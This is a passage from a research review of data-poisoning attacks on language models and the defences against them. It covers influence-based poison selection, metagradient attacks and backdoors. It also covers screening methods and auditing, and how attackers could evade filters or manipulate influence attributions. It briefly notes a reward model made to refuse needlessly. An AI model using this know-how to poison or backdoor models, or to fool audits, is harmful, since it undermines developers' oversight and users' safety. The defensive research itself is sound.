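where c is a constant, aᵢ is the separate effect of example i, and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having both i and j. The sums run over the examples and pairs in the set, and the dots stand for larger groups. An additive method keeps only the aᵢ. It therefore overrates redundant examples, whose bᵢⱼ is negative, and underrates complementary ones, whose bᵢⱼ is positive.

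Suppose examples A and B would each raise the attack's success by 10 points and C would raise it by 6. A and B are near-duplicates, so together they raise it by only 11. A and C teach the model different things and together raise it by 20. Adding the separate effects predicts 20 for A and B and 16 for A and C, so an attacker who can use two examples and relies on these sums would choose A and B, the worse pair, even with perfect knowledge of each example's own effect.

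The refusal task shows how large these interactions can be. Four copies of the single most effective example never produced the behaviour. The four examples that were most effective individually produced it 49% of the time. A set that the researchers built up by testing every possible addition produced it 76% of the time, up from 33% when the set had three examples and 0% when it had two.

Part of that jump probably comes from how the researchers measured success. The model always gave its most probable response, so poison could make a refusal steadily more likely with no visible effect until it became more likely than the ordinary answer. Consistent with this, 82% of random refusal sets scored exactly zero, but the loss on the target response still differed between them. A quantity that varies smoothly might therefore be easier to steer by adding up effects than a success rate is.

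Searching a larger pool for high influence scores can make poisoning less successful. When Muhamed and colleagues expanded the pool of candidates from 900 to 50,000, the best TRAK scores rose, but the success rate fell from 36% to 16%. The highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate, and a larger pool contains more extreme errors. The learned scorer's success rate rose from 60% to 68% with the larger pool, probably because the researchers kept testing the sets it ranked highest and retraining it on the results. Penalising similar examples helped the influence methods, but they still succeeded less often than the learned scorer.

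### What this means for patterning

Patterning is also additive, so it ignores interactions between documents. Differentiating the posterior average a second time shows what this leaves out. If the new mixture gives weights hᵢ to various added documents, then

Δ⟨φ⟩ ≈ nβ Σ hᵢ χᵢ + ½ (nβ)² Σ hᵢ hⱼ κᵢⱼ

The pseudoinverse uses only the first sum, which contains the susceptibilities. The second sum captures redundancy and complementarity between documents through κᵢⱼ, a three-way version of the covariance. It is the product of three deviations from the mean, those of φ and of each of the two documents' relative losses, averaged over nearby weight settings. Doubling the shift doubles the first sum and quadruples the second, so interactions between documents matter more as the attacker tries to change more. Researchers could estimate κᵢⱼ from the samples they already take, but 900 documents have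 more than 400,000 pairs, and three-way averages are noisier than covariances.

A few poisoned documents can change a model a lot. Four poisoned examples among 200 clean ones are only 2% of the data, but they teach the model a response it would otherwise never give, which makes it very different from the model used to make the influence estimates. The estimates would be unreliable for the same reason if an attacker wanted to install a new mechanism. They are more reliable for an attacker who only wants to nudge an existing mechanism, which fits what Rosser and colleagues found with the ciphers.

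Patterning did succeed with some large changes, in the bracket task and the reward model. Those experiments changed thousands of examples at once, so errors in individual estimates could partly cancel out. An attacker choosing a handful of examples doesn't have that advantage.

Patterning also depends on reweighting, and Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found that reweighting can have little effect. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters and used influence functions to find the examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then either doubled the weight of those examples, which made up 2.5% of the data, or deleted them. The effects were small and erratic, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and were not reliably better than those of reweighting random examples. Multipliers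 other than two didn't help.

The same examples had much stronger effects when the researchers kept the questions and rewrote the answers. They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on the 7-billion-parameter model. The scores below are from HarmBench, a safety test on which a lower score means a less safe model.

| Change to the fine-tuning data | HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.841 |
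| Delete the examples that influence ranked as most helpful to refusal | 0.825 |
| Delete random examples | 0.806 |
| Rewrite the answers of random examples to oppose refusal | 0.631 |
| Rewrite the answers of the examples ranked as most helpful | 0.416 |

On this test, choosing examples by influence instead of at random doubled the damage from rewriting them but made no difference to the damage from deleting them. On one of the other four tests of harmful requests, the randomly chosen examples did slightly more damage. The rewritten answers also openly show the unwanted behaviour, so this would be an ordinary output attack that a reviewer could see.

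These results are hard to reconcile with those of Chen, Luo and Pan, who also worked on this study. In their other experiments, deleting samples chosen by influence estimates delayed the induction circuit. But they intervened during pretraining, as the circuit was forming. Reweighting may work better on a mechanism that is still forming than on a behaviour that a model has mostly acquired before fine-tuning.

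Another possible reason for the conflict is that "influence" covers several quantities. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used an image classifier simple enough for them to calculate effects accurately. Examples ranked differently depending on whether they were deleted or given more weight, and on whether the effect was measured on the model's loss or on the score it gives to an answer. The ranking after a single training step was almost unrelated to the ranking after the model had fully readjusted. A susceptibility describes the effect of slight reweighting around a finished model, but an attacker usually has to add documents before training starts. Even a perfect estimate of a susceptibility could therefore be a poor guide to the effect of adding those documents.

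### More exact estimates make stronger attacks

The failures above involve approximations. Two groups have done better by calculating metagradients, which measure how the whole training process responds to its data. This requires working backwards through every training step, whereas a classical influence function uses only the finished model.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, found a way to compute metagradients, the gradients of a trained model's behavior with respect to training choices such as its data, without storing every intermediate state of the model. They used it to poison an image classifier, lowering its overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. However, they found that metagradients of ordinary training procedures are often infinite or otherwise unhelpful, and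 that the procedure has to be redesigned to make them useful, which a developer can do but an outside attacker cannot.

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) applied metagradients to text in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. They trained one language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2, a small older model, on the paraphrases would create a chosen pattern in its weights. In one experiment, training on 98,304 paraphrases moved 441 weights up or down so that the directions of change formed a scannable QR code. In a similar experiment with a smaller pattern, the paraphrases still looked like ordinary rewordings of Wikipedia.

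This shows that someone can work back from a target inside a model to natural-looking documents, at least under ideal conditions. Success depended on how accurate the calculation was. With the smaller pattern of 42 weights, only metagradients through all 96 training steps produced a perfect copy, on the second attempt. Versions that assumed a simpler training algorithm failed, including one equivalent to a standard approximation of influence.

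But the paraphrases were the only text that GPT-2 saw during this extra training, and Thrush and colleagues knew its starting weights exactly. An outside attacker's documents would be a tiny part of the training corpus. A circuit would also have to compute something useful, which the QR code doesn't, and ordinary training would keep adjusting it.

### Testing with carefully chosen poison

Tests with randomly chosen poison understate the worst case. An evaluator who tried one random set of four examples on the refusal task would most likely see no effect and might conclude that four poisoned examples are harmless, when a better set of four works 72% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report how hard they searched for an effective set, as well as how many examples they used. The 250-document result came from poison that nobody had selected for effectiveness, so it isn't a lower limit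 on the number of documents an attack needs.

The search is affordable for fine-tuning attacks. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that one of their main experiments would cost an attacker $75 to $150 in rented computing. The search also doesn't require access to the model's internals. They tested it through a commercial fine-tuning service on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, using two poisoned examples and 200 trial runs. The learned scorer reached 72%, compared with 46% for the best random set. Sets chosen for Llama also beat random sets on six of nine other models in two of the three tasks, and on four in the third.

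Evaluators should also repeat their tests with their actual training procedure, because a single negative result can be due to luck. When the researchers doubled the clean data, their chosen sets stopped working entirely under a simplified procedure with no randomness. Under ordinary training with random batches, the same data gave success rates of up to 71% in some runs.

Muhamed and colleagues didn't test their poison sets against active defences or try to make them hard to detect, so selected poison might be easier to filter out than random poison. They also didn't test pretraining, where each trial would mean pretraining a model, though an attacker could use small models for the trials. In their fine-tuning experiments, a scorer trained on small runs found strong sets for larger runs, with an average success rate of 69%, compared with 34% for the best of ten random sets.

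### What an attacker aiming at a mechanism would still need

An attacker targeting a model's internal mechanisms would first need a proxy, a model similar enough to the victim that measurements on one apply to the other. Data changes calculated on one model have worked well on others in the same family, but Infusion's edits and the reward-model weights were generally much weaker on other kinds of model. Open-weight models make good proxies for their own fine-tuned descendants, but if a company hasn't trained the target model yet, the attacker has to guess which proxy will be similar enough.

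The attacker would also need a metric that rises as the desired mechanism gets stronger. Researchers have one for the induction circuit but no reliable one for refusal. Targeting a poorly chosen metric can have serious side effects, as it did in the reward model.

Measuring susceptibilities also takes a lot of computing. It took 2,000 processor-hours for the reward model, about 26 times what Muhamed and colleagues needed for one of their searches. A government or a large company could afford this for a mid-sized model, but a lone attacker probably couldn't.

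The hardest part is turning patterning's tiny and sometimes negative weights into documents that someone can plant. Infusion's edits and Thrush and colleagues' paraphrases are two ways to avoid this problem, but the edits barely changed a language model and the paraphrases weren't mixed with other text. Nobody has yet generated a small number of documents that, mixed into an ordinary corpus, change a chosen circuit in a model trained from scratch.

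## Screening training data and tracing its effects

A developer's clear advantage over most attackers is access to the whole training set. The developer can record where each document came from, filter out suspicious text, look for documents that the model represents unusually, and estimate how each document would affect the model. If the finished model behaves oddly, the developer can try to work out which documents caused it. Researchers designed nearly all of these defences for attacks on outputs, and several work only if the poisoned documents look wrong in some way.

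### Provenance and access control

Provenance records show who supplied each document, when the developer collected it and how heavily the model trained on it. They help against poison that looks ordinary because they don't depend on a document's content. In the reward-model experiment, every training pair had a field naming its source, so the researchers could trace most of the pairs behind the safety problem to one supplier.

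The records need to cover more than text. Someone inside a company could suppress a circuit by changing the weights of documents in training, as Wang and Murfet did with tokens, and searching the text would not reveal it. To catch this, a developer needs a log of these weights and limits on who can change them. The records also need to include the order of the data. Chen, Luo and Pan could rerun the formation of induction heads with selected samples removed because Pythia's developers had published the original data order and intermediate versions of the models.

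Developers also have to keep the training data, because an auditor can't use the methods described below without it. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers from poisoned models, assumes that the auditor has no training data, since an attacker may have deleted it or the model may have come from someone who never released the data.

Provenance does little to narrow the search when the source is the open web, and a trusted source can also contain poisoned data. Provenance is most useful for data from a few identifiable suppliers, such as preference pairs.

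### Filters that read the text

Content filters flag suspicious words, unusual word frequencies or harmful statements, often by having another language model judge the text. They can catch odd trigger strings and openly harmful answers. They are weakest against mechanism attacks, because every document in such an attack may be accurate and harmless.

In the bracket task, both rules label the added strings identically and correctly, so a reviewer could have checked all 18,300 "almost nested" strings without finding a mistake. Counting the strings of each kind would have exposed the change, but the defender would first have had to decide which kinds to count. "Almost nested" is not an obvious category, and the researchers noticed it only after measuring susceptibilities. Ordinary text can be sorted into far more categories than bracket strings can.

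Attacks on a model's outputs can also leave no visible evidence in the training data. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up that model's traits, such as a fondness for owls, even when the text has no apparent connection to them. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poison that survived eleven data-level defences.

### Outliers in the model's representations

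Another approach is to run each training example through a model and record the activations, which are the numbers a layer outputs. Poisoned examples that share a trigger may have different activations from clean examples, even if they look normal to a person. Activation clustering uses the activations to split each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspect. The spectral-signature method finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and flags the examples furthest along it.

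Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on image classifiers in *Delta-Influence*. In one test, they poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images with a faint pattern and a false label. Spectral signatures found 88% of the poisoned images, but only 1.3% of the flagged images were poisoned, barely better than the 1% expected by chance. The method must therefore have flagged about 34,000 images, two-thirds of the dataset. Activation clustering found 99% of the poisoned images but flagged about 22,500 images in total.

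Screening a model's activations can miss poisoned data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared 512 examples from a model biased towards an animal with 512 from an unbiased one, and the average activations contained no evidence of the animal. The gradients, which show how training on the examples would change the model, partly revealed the bias. But the signal's strength varied between models, and the signal disappeared when the bias came from a prompt.

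An attack on a mechanism may not produce outliers either. The pseudoinverse spreads a change thinly over many documents, so none of them has to be unusual. An attacker who instead adds thousands of examples of a rare kind might create a visible cluster.

### Predicting what data will do to a model

If poisoned documents look ordinary, a defender can try to screen them by their effects. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method for character traits. The researchers have a model answer questions both with and without a trait such as sycophancy, which is insincere flattery. They subtract the average activations of one set of answers from those of the other, which gives a direction v for the trait. Each training example, made up of a prompt x and an answer y, then gets a score called the projection difference:

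score = v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

Here a stands for the activations and y′ for the answer the model would have given by itself. A high score means the training answer lies further towards the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it should push the model towards the trait.

Anthropic tested this on a million real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on high-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and models trained on low-scoring examples usually showed less. The pattern held even after a language-model judge had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining examples were hard to recognise as a problem, such as answers to vague questions, which encouraged the model to make things up. This is good evidence that internal measurements can find harmful data that a content filter misses.

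The score describes an example's activations, though, and not how training on it would change the model elsewhere. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, estimate that change directly. They use an influence function, but replace the usual target, the loss on one test answer, with the strength of a concept inside the model:

I(z) = ∇f_v(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

f_v is the model's activation along the direction v on a test prompt, L(z) is the loss on training example z, and H is the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference is what remains after replacing H and the terms that link the two examples with identity matrices. A still simpler version, the vector filter, drops the model's own answer and uses only v · a(x, y).

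They tested these methods on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong. Training on such data can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute did well when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour being measured, as with misaligned opinions. On incorrect maths answers, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, probably because the model doesn't represent a wrong sum as malicious, even though training on it can make the model malicious. This failure is a concern for defenders looking for mechanism attacks, because the data in those attacks may also have nothing obviously in common with its effect.

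The more reliable method is also much slower. The last column of the table extrapolates Kowal and colleagues' timings to a corpus of 100 million documents, assuming a single machine like theirs and documents of similar length.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 100 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 66 days |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 164 days |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 3.7 years |

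A large developer could divide this work among many machines. The estimate for Concept Influence doesn't include calculating the inverse Hessian, which itself takes a lot of compute.

The researchers also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a real-world set of conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. A model trained on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest also scored 67 for following instructions, but only 0.8 for evil. A developer with plentiful fine-tuning data can therefore use a very strict filter. Strict filtering is harder in pretraining, where discarding 95% of the data would be a serious loss.

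All these methods require the defender to name a trait and produce examples of it, so a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants can't calculate v. Kowal and colleagues suggest replacing the direction with a circuit, but leave this for future work.

### Searching for effects nobody has named

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compare the preferred and rejected answers in a preference dataset, so they don't have to choose a trait in advance. They break the model's activity into features with a sparse autoencoder, then test statistically which features are more common in the preferred or the rejected answers. A person reviews the list and decides what the model should not learn. On Dolci, an open preference dataset, this review helped them identify a weakening of the model's safeguards.

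The researchers also planted traits in 5% of the training prompts and tried several ways to stop the model from learning them. Changing the reward, the prompts or the internal activations during training usually worked. Removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread thinly through an answer. But the researchers already knew which traits they had planted, so the experiment didn't test whether they could have discovered them.

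Another method works on whole datasets. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, consider a supplier that uses one model with a hidden trait to generate several datasets. They fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset and record how its weights change. The datasets teach different skills to different degrees, but each teaches the trait by about the same amount. The estimate of the trait's direction is therefore

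û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes differ. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 10, 2 and 6 units along a skill's direction and by 1.05, 1.05 and 0.9 along the trait's. The skill has the larger average, 6 compared with 1. But its variance is 10.7, compared with 0.005 for the trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives 0.56 for the skill and 200 for the trait, so the estimate points almost entirely at the trait. An auditor can then exaggerate that direction in the model and see what it starts talking about. In tests with hidden preferences for animals, this revealed the animal.

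Egan and colleagues argue that the method fails only when the threat is small, because a trait that appears unevenly across datasets won't reliably pass to the trained model. This argument isn't convincing for deliberate poisoning, since an attacker could poison one dataset heavily and leave the others clean. The method also assumes that the task doesn't require the trait. A mechanism attack can break that assumption, as in the bracket task, which the model performed using the counting rule.

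In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for a readable prompt that explains a dataset. In the standard subliminal-learning setting, they reliably recovered prompts that named the hidden trait. An auditor can easily check such a prompt, but the method may not help with a circuit that no short instruction describes.

### Two faults found through susceptibilities

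Defenders can also use patterning. In the reward-model experiment, each training pair has a susceptibility profile, a list with one number per observable that estimates how giving the pair more weight would change that observable. A defender can look for groups of pairs with unusual profiles without first deciding what kind of text to look for.

Wang and colleagues found that 2,504 of the 77,012 pairs in the original dataset (3.25%) had exactly the same profile. The prompts in these pairs were so long that the software cut off the text before the prompt ended. The model therefore received neither answer, and the preferred and rejected versions were identical.

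The mathematics explains the identical profiles. The loss on a pair is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and σ converts their difference into a probability. If the two inputs are identical, the difference is zero and the loss is log 2, whatever the model's weights are. The susceptibility of an observable φ is then

χ = −Cov[φ, log 2 − L] = Cov[φ, L]

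because a constant has no covariance with anything. L is the average loss over the dataset, so nothing specific to the pair remains in the formula, and every broken pair gets the same value.

Nobody had poisoned these pairs, and the researchers removed them. A content filter working on the original text would have missed the fault, because the answers differed before truncation. Comparing the two inputs after truncation would have found it with much less work, if someone had thought to do it.

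The other find is the 2,112 pairs that caused the reward model's needless refusals. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a penalty on long answers would reduce the influence of pairs whose rejected answer was a short refusal, so they searched for common refusal phrases and compared the average weights that patterning had assigned.

| Group of training pairs | Number | Average weight | Share with a negative weight |
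|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 74,508 | 0.97 | 5.3% |
| Only the rejected answer is a refusal, and the preferred answer is more than twice as long | 2,112 | 0.27 | 27.3% |
| Same, but one to two times as long | 587 | 0.67 | 19.8% |
| Same, but no longer | 767 | 1.07 | 2.6% |

The average weight fell steeply as the preferred answer got longer. Length explained about 60% of the reduction in the first group, and the rest was specific to refusals.

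The most important step in this example was retraining with those weights reset, which recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. The weights alone showed that these pairs had been treated unusually, but retraining was needed to show that this treatment had caused most of the damage. The reweighting did the harm by suppressing pairs that were not themselves poisoned, so a defender who looked only for harmful documents would have missed the cause.

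Unusual weights can also be misleading. Patterning gave low weights to a whole source of training pairs called magpie_ultra, but the samples Wang and colleagues looked at seemed reasonable. The pairs' susceptibilities suggested that they generally helped the model but helped most on questions where length and formatting pointed to the correct answer. A developer who automatically discarded low-weighted sources would have thrown away useful data.

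### From a suspicious behaviour back to documents

After a model misbehaves, a defender can look for the training examples that most influenced the output. This works very well under favourable conditions. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples with a trigger, then used a prompt that set off the backdoor to search for them. A method based on gradients of the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

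Li and colleagues found the same weakness in images. Standard attribution ranks training images by their influence on one wrong prediction, so some clean images rank near the top because they strongly influence many predictions. Their method, Delta-Influence, breaks the link to the attack by giving the misclassified image a random label and blurring, rotating or recolouring it, then measures how much each training image's influence falls. For example, a poisoned image's influence might fall from 5 to −1, while a clean image's falls from 6 to 5.5. Standard attribution would rank the clean image higher, but the poisoned image's influence falls much more. The researchers repeat this with several different changes and flag the training images whose influence falls sharply nearly every time.

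The table compares Delta-Influence with two standard methods on CIFAR-10. EK-FAC is a widely used approximation for influence functions. In the correct-label attack, the poisoned images carry a faint pattern but keep their true labels. Recall is the share of poisoned images that a method finds, and precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned.

| Method | False-label attack: recall | False-label attack: precision | Correct-label attack: recall | Correct-label attack: precision |
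|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 70.6% | 1.4% | 49.8% | 1.0% |
| EK-FAC | 100% | 2.9% | 17.4% | 0.8% |
| Delta-Influence | 100% | 13.3% | 19.4% | 3.3% |

Removing the images that Delta-Influence flagged and then retraining the model brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets. Using EK-FAC to flag the images achieved this in three of the six. Delta-Influence also flagged many clean images, but removing them barely reduced the model's accuracy.

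A defender doesn't always need to find every poisoned image, so recall alone is a poor guide to whether a defence will work. In the correct-label attack on CIFAR-10, removing the 19.4% of poisoned images that Delta-Influence found ended the attack, while removing the other 80.6% had no effect. By contrast, the researchers had to remove nearly every poisoned image to stop the attack in the false-label columns.

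Delta-Influence needs at least one input on which the attack has visibly succeeded, and the defender of a backdoored model may never see one. On CIFAR-10, starting instead from a known poisoned training image left the attack fully effective. Li and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the method's performance on language models is unknown.

### From a suspicious component back to documents

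A defender who finds an unexpected circuit could instead start from the circuit and look for the training samples that most influenced it. The method that Chen, Luo and Pan used for induction heads requires a measure of what the component does and a way to isolate its weights. They give versions for attention heads, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. In their smallest model, the samples that most influenced one induction head largely overlapped with those for other induction heads, but not with those for other kinds of heads. The ranking of samples therefore reflected what a head did, as a defender would need it to.

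But scoring the full corpus took too much computation even for these small models, so the researchers scored only the data from the period when the heads formed. A defender would need saved versions of the model to find that period. The samples were also spread evenly through the period, so there was no suspicious burst of data to look for.

Deleting the top-ranked samples only delayed the formation of induction heads. Deletion might work better against a planted mechanism that depends on far fewer documents, but the experiment didn't test this because none of its data was poisoned.

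### Attackers who expect attribution

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, show that someone who controls training can change influence scores without changing the data. They adjusted a model's weights so that a chosen training example became one of the most influential, while test accuracy stayed close to the original. In an earlier version, they moved between 64% and 88% of their chosen examples to first place, depending on the dataset, losing at most three points of accuracy. They also proved that this manipulation is impossible for some examples.

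The models were simple linear classifiers built on features from a larger network, and the attacker wanted to raise scores to be paid more for data. A poisoner would want to lower them, or to push innocent documents up the ranking and waste the auditor's time. This attack requires control over training, which someone who can only add documents doesn't have. The attack matters when one company trains a model and another audits it, because the auditor may be calculating influence on a model that its developer has prepared for the audit. An auditor can avoid this by retraining the model from the recorded data, but that takes much more computation.

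Attackers who control only the data can still try to write poison with less influence. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) tested this on models that summarise documents. Its defence picks out the most influential training examples and checks them for toxicity, reversed sentiment, factual errors or demographic bias. Between 85% and 92% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Removing the poison's effect restored 85% of the models' original behaviour on average, or 78% to 82% when the attacker had adapted to the defence.

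That is a fairly small loss, but the test conditions favoured the defence. The content checks matched the attacks the researchers had chosen, and between 2.5% and 50% of the data was poisoned. Even 2.5% is 10,000 times the share in a corpus with 250 poisoned documents among 100 million.

### What a filter leaves behind

When poison is that rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly clean documents. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, it flags 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones, and leaves 25 poisoned documents in the corpus. In general, if π is the poisoned share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

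precision = rπ / [ rπ + f(1 − π) ]

which here is about 0.2%. The table applies the same error rates to other cases. The rows with two filters assume that the filters make their mistakes independently.

| Case | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Precision | Poisoned documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 in 100 million | 225 | 100,000 | 0.2% | 25 |
| Same, removing what either of two filters flags | 247.5 | 200,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 |
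| Same, removing only what both filters flag | 202.5 | 100 | 67% | 47.5 |
| 50 in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 | 45 | 10 | 82% | 5 |
| 1.2 million in 100 million | 1.08 million | 98,800 | 92% | 120,000 |

Whether 0.2% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged documents. If people have to read them, 100,000 documents at a minute each would take one person about 42 working weeks. If the developer deletes them automatically, the corpus loses only 0.1% of its text. Deletion is usually worthwhile, but the losses may not be evenly spread. For instance, a filter that tends to flag repetitive text would remove some of the documents that most help induction heads form, so it could change how a mechanism develops.

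The 25 remaining documents would probably be too few for the gibberish backdoor, which failed with 100. But an attacker who knew the filter's recall could plant 2,500 documents and expect 250 to get through. The filter would make the attack ten times as much work, which might stop someone who has to place documents by hand but probably not someone with automated accounts. In fine-tuning, even the five documents left in the fourth row could be too many, since Muhamed and colleagues planted backdoors with as few as two well-chosen examples.

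A filter's recall also depends on which documents an attacker submits. An attacker who can test documents against the filter, or against one like it, will submit only those that pass, and recall on those documents could be close to zero. A second filter helps only if it relies on different evidence. Two language models that read the same text will tend to miss the same documents, but a check on where documents came from might catch some that a text filter misses.

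The rarity of poison may be less of a problem when screening for an attack on a mechanism. In the experiments so far, the smallest share of data that changed a circuit was 1.2%. At that share, shown in the table's last row, more than nine in ten flagged documents would be poisoned. However, the row assumes 90% recall, which is hard to justify when the poisoned documents are accurate, harmless and individually unremarkable. Even with that recall, 120,000 poisoned documents would remain, and no published experiment shows how many a developer could safely leave in.

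## Watching mechanisms form during training

If poisoned documents get past the filters, a developer's next chance to notice them is during training, when the mechanism they support begins to form. Developers already save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals so that they can resume a run after a failure. They can also measure each checkpoint to look for a mechanism that develops unusually. No known published study has tried this against an attack, so the evidence comes from experiments that steered circuits openly and from studies of ordinary training.

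### What a developer can record

A score for a circuit that researchers already understand takes the least compute to record. The prefix matching score for induction heads, for example, needs only a few forward passes on repeated text. Chen, Luo and Pan also recorded the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50 tokens. This difference becomes more negative as the model gets better at using context, and it moved together with the induction score.

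A probe, a simple linear formula for estimating a quantity from a model's activations, can score well before the model has learned anything. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) followed a circuit for closing nested brackets through all 154 published checkpoints of Pythia-1B. A probe could estimate the nesting depth from the untrained network with an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. For the distance to the last unclosed bracket, R² rose from 0.03 to 0.68, so the model learned to represent that distance during training. A developer who records probe scores therefore needs the untrained model's scores for comparison.

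Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient without already knowing a circuit. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated it for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. It rose smoothly in all but the three smallest models, which would make a sudden jump easy to spot. But it is a single number for the whole model, so a jump wouldn't show which mechanism had changed.

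Susceptibilities give more detail. Baker and colleagues used them to measure how each attention head responded to six kinds of token, including word endings, spaces and repeated pairs. The responses barely correlated with the tokens' losses or with the effect of removing the head, so they provide information that those two measurements don't. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* followed a model that simulates colliding grains and found that one susceptibility changed sign as the model learned to handle collisions.

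A developer can also compare the features in a model's checkpoints with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), one feature of Pythia-1B responded to the word fragment "-ans". Its relative effect was 0.53 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.33 after 4 billion and 0.15 after 286 billion. The method can find features nobody has named in advance, but it works less well on checkpoints that are far apart, where more of the crosscoder's features never activate.

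### Computing cost and model size

Urdshals and colleagues took about 3.5 hours on an H200 graphics processor to make one estimate of the learning coefficient for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. The sampler processed 12,800 stretches of text, about as many as the model processed in 12.5 of its 143,000 training steps. Measuring 154 checkpoints would take about 540 hours and process 1.3% as much text as training did. Estimating the coefficient separately for each of 1,000 attention heads would take about 3,500 hours per checkpoint if each estimate took as long.

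Susceptibilities require more computation. Wang and Murfet needed about 40 million forward passes to map one checkpoint of their small language model, nearly three times as many as they needed to train it. Mapping 20 checkpoints would take more than 50 times the computation of training. Most of this computation goes to the tokens being measured, so a developer could greatly reduce it by following a small, fixed set of tokens.

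The table gives the largest model that each of these studies followed through training.

| Measurement | What it requires | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and removal tests for a known circuit | Knowing the circuit | 1 billion parameters |
| Learning coefficient of the whole model | About 3.5 H200 hours per checkpoint at the largest size | 6.9 billion |
| Sensitivity of each component | Calculating how the loss curves for all 144 components | 1 billion |
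| Susceptibilities | Nearly three times the training computation per checkpoint, in a 3-million-parameter model | 15 million |
| Crosscoder | Training a crosscoder for each group of checkpoints | 1 billion |

Wang and colleagues measured susceptibilities in a 9-billion-parameter reward model, but only after it had finished training.

### Whether the measurements follow the mechanism

Ji and colleagues ran the best test so far of whether general measurements reveal a particular circuit. They first identified 26 components of the bracket circuit by removing parts of the model and observing the effect. Then they measured all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the other main component of a transformer, without using what they knew about the circuit.

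One of their measurements was how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in a component's weights. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in this sensitivity had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much the model relied on the component. The correlation was nearly the same, 0.50, when they compared each component's sensitivity with the median reliance across the whole model. The sensitivity mostly followed a trend that all the components shared, so it would be a poor way to locate a planted mechanism.

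Ji and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient by counting the directions in which a component's weights are constrained. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in the model's reliance on components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for components inside it. They attribute the weaker correlation to circuit components growing by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't add to the count. If they are right, the coefficient could miss an attack that strengthens an existing circuit.

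They also found that the usual sampling procedure moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions, so estimates made this way may not describe the trained model well. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and may be biased. But over at least a large part of training, the estimates closely matched how finely the weights had to be stored to keep the loss from rising much.

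Ji and colleagues got much better results by scaling a component's output slightly and measuring how the predictions responded. Changes in this response had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the model's reliance on the component, and it was specific to that component. A developer could use this method on a large model, but would still have to choose inputs that exercise the mechanism, and the choice matters a lot. At the last checkpoint, the estimated learning coefficients and the removal tests ranked components similarly on artificial brackets (a correlation of 0.64), but much less so on brackets in natural text (0.16).

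### Signs that someone has steered a circuit

When Wang and Murfet reweighted the training data that contributes to the induction circuit, the circuit formed earlier or hardly formed at all, and its strength and number of attention heads changed. A developer could look for the same changes by comparing a training run with similar runs on clean data.

A check at the end of training can miss some interventions on a model's internal mechanisms. It would have missed those by Chen, Luo and Pan, which mainly changed when the circuit formed. Wang and Murfet's figures, given in the table, show the same difficulty. For one finished model per setting, the table lists the share of the variance in susceptibilities that belongs to the mode they associate with the induction circuit.

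| Model | Share of variance |
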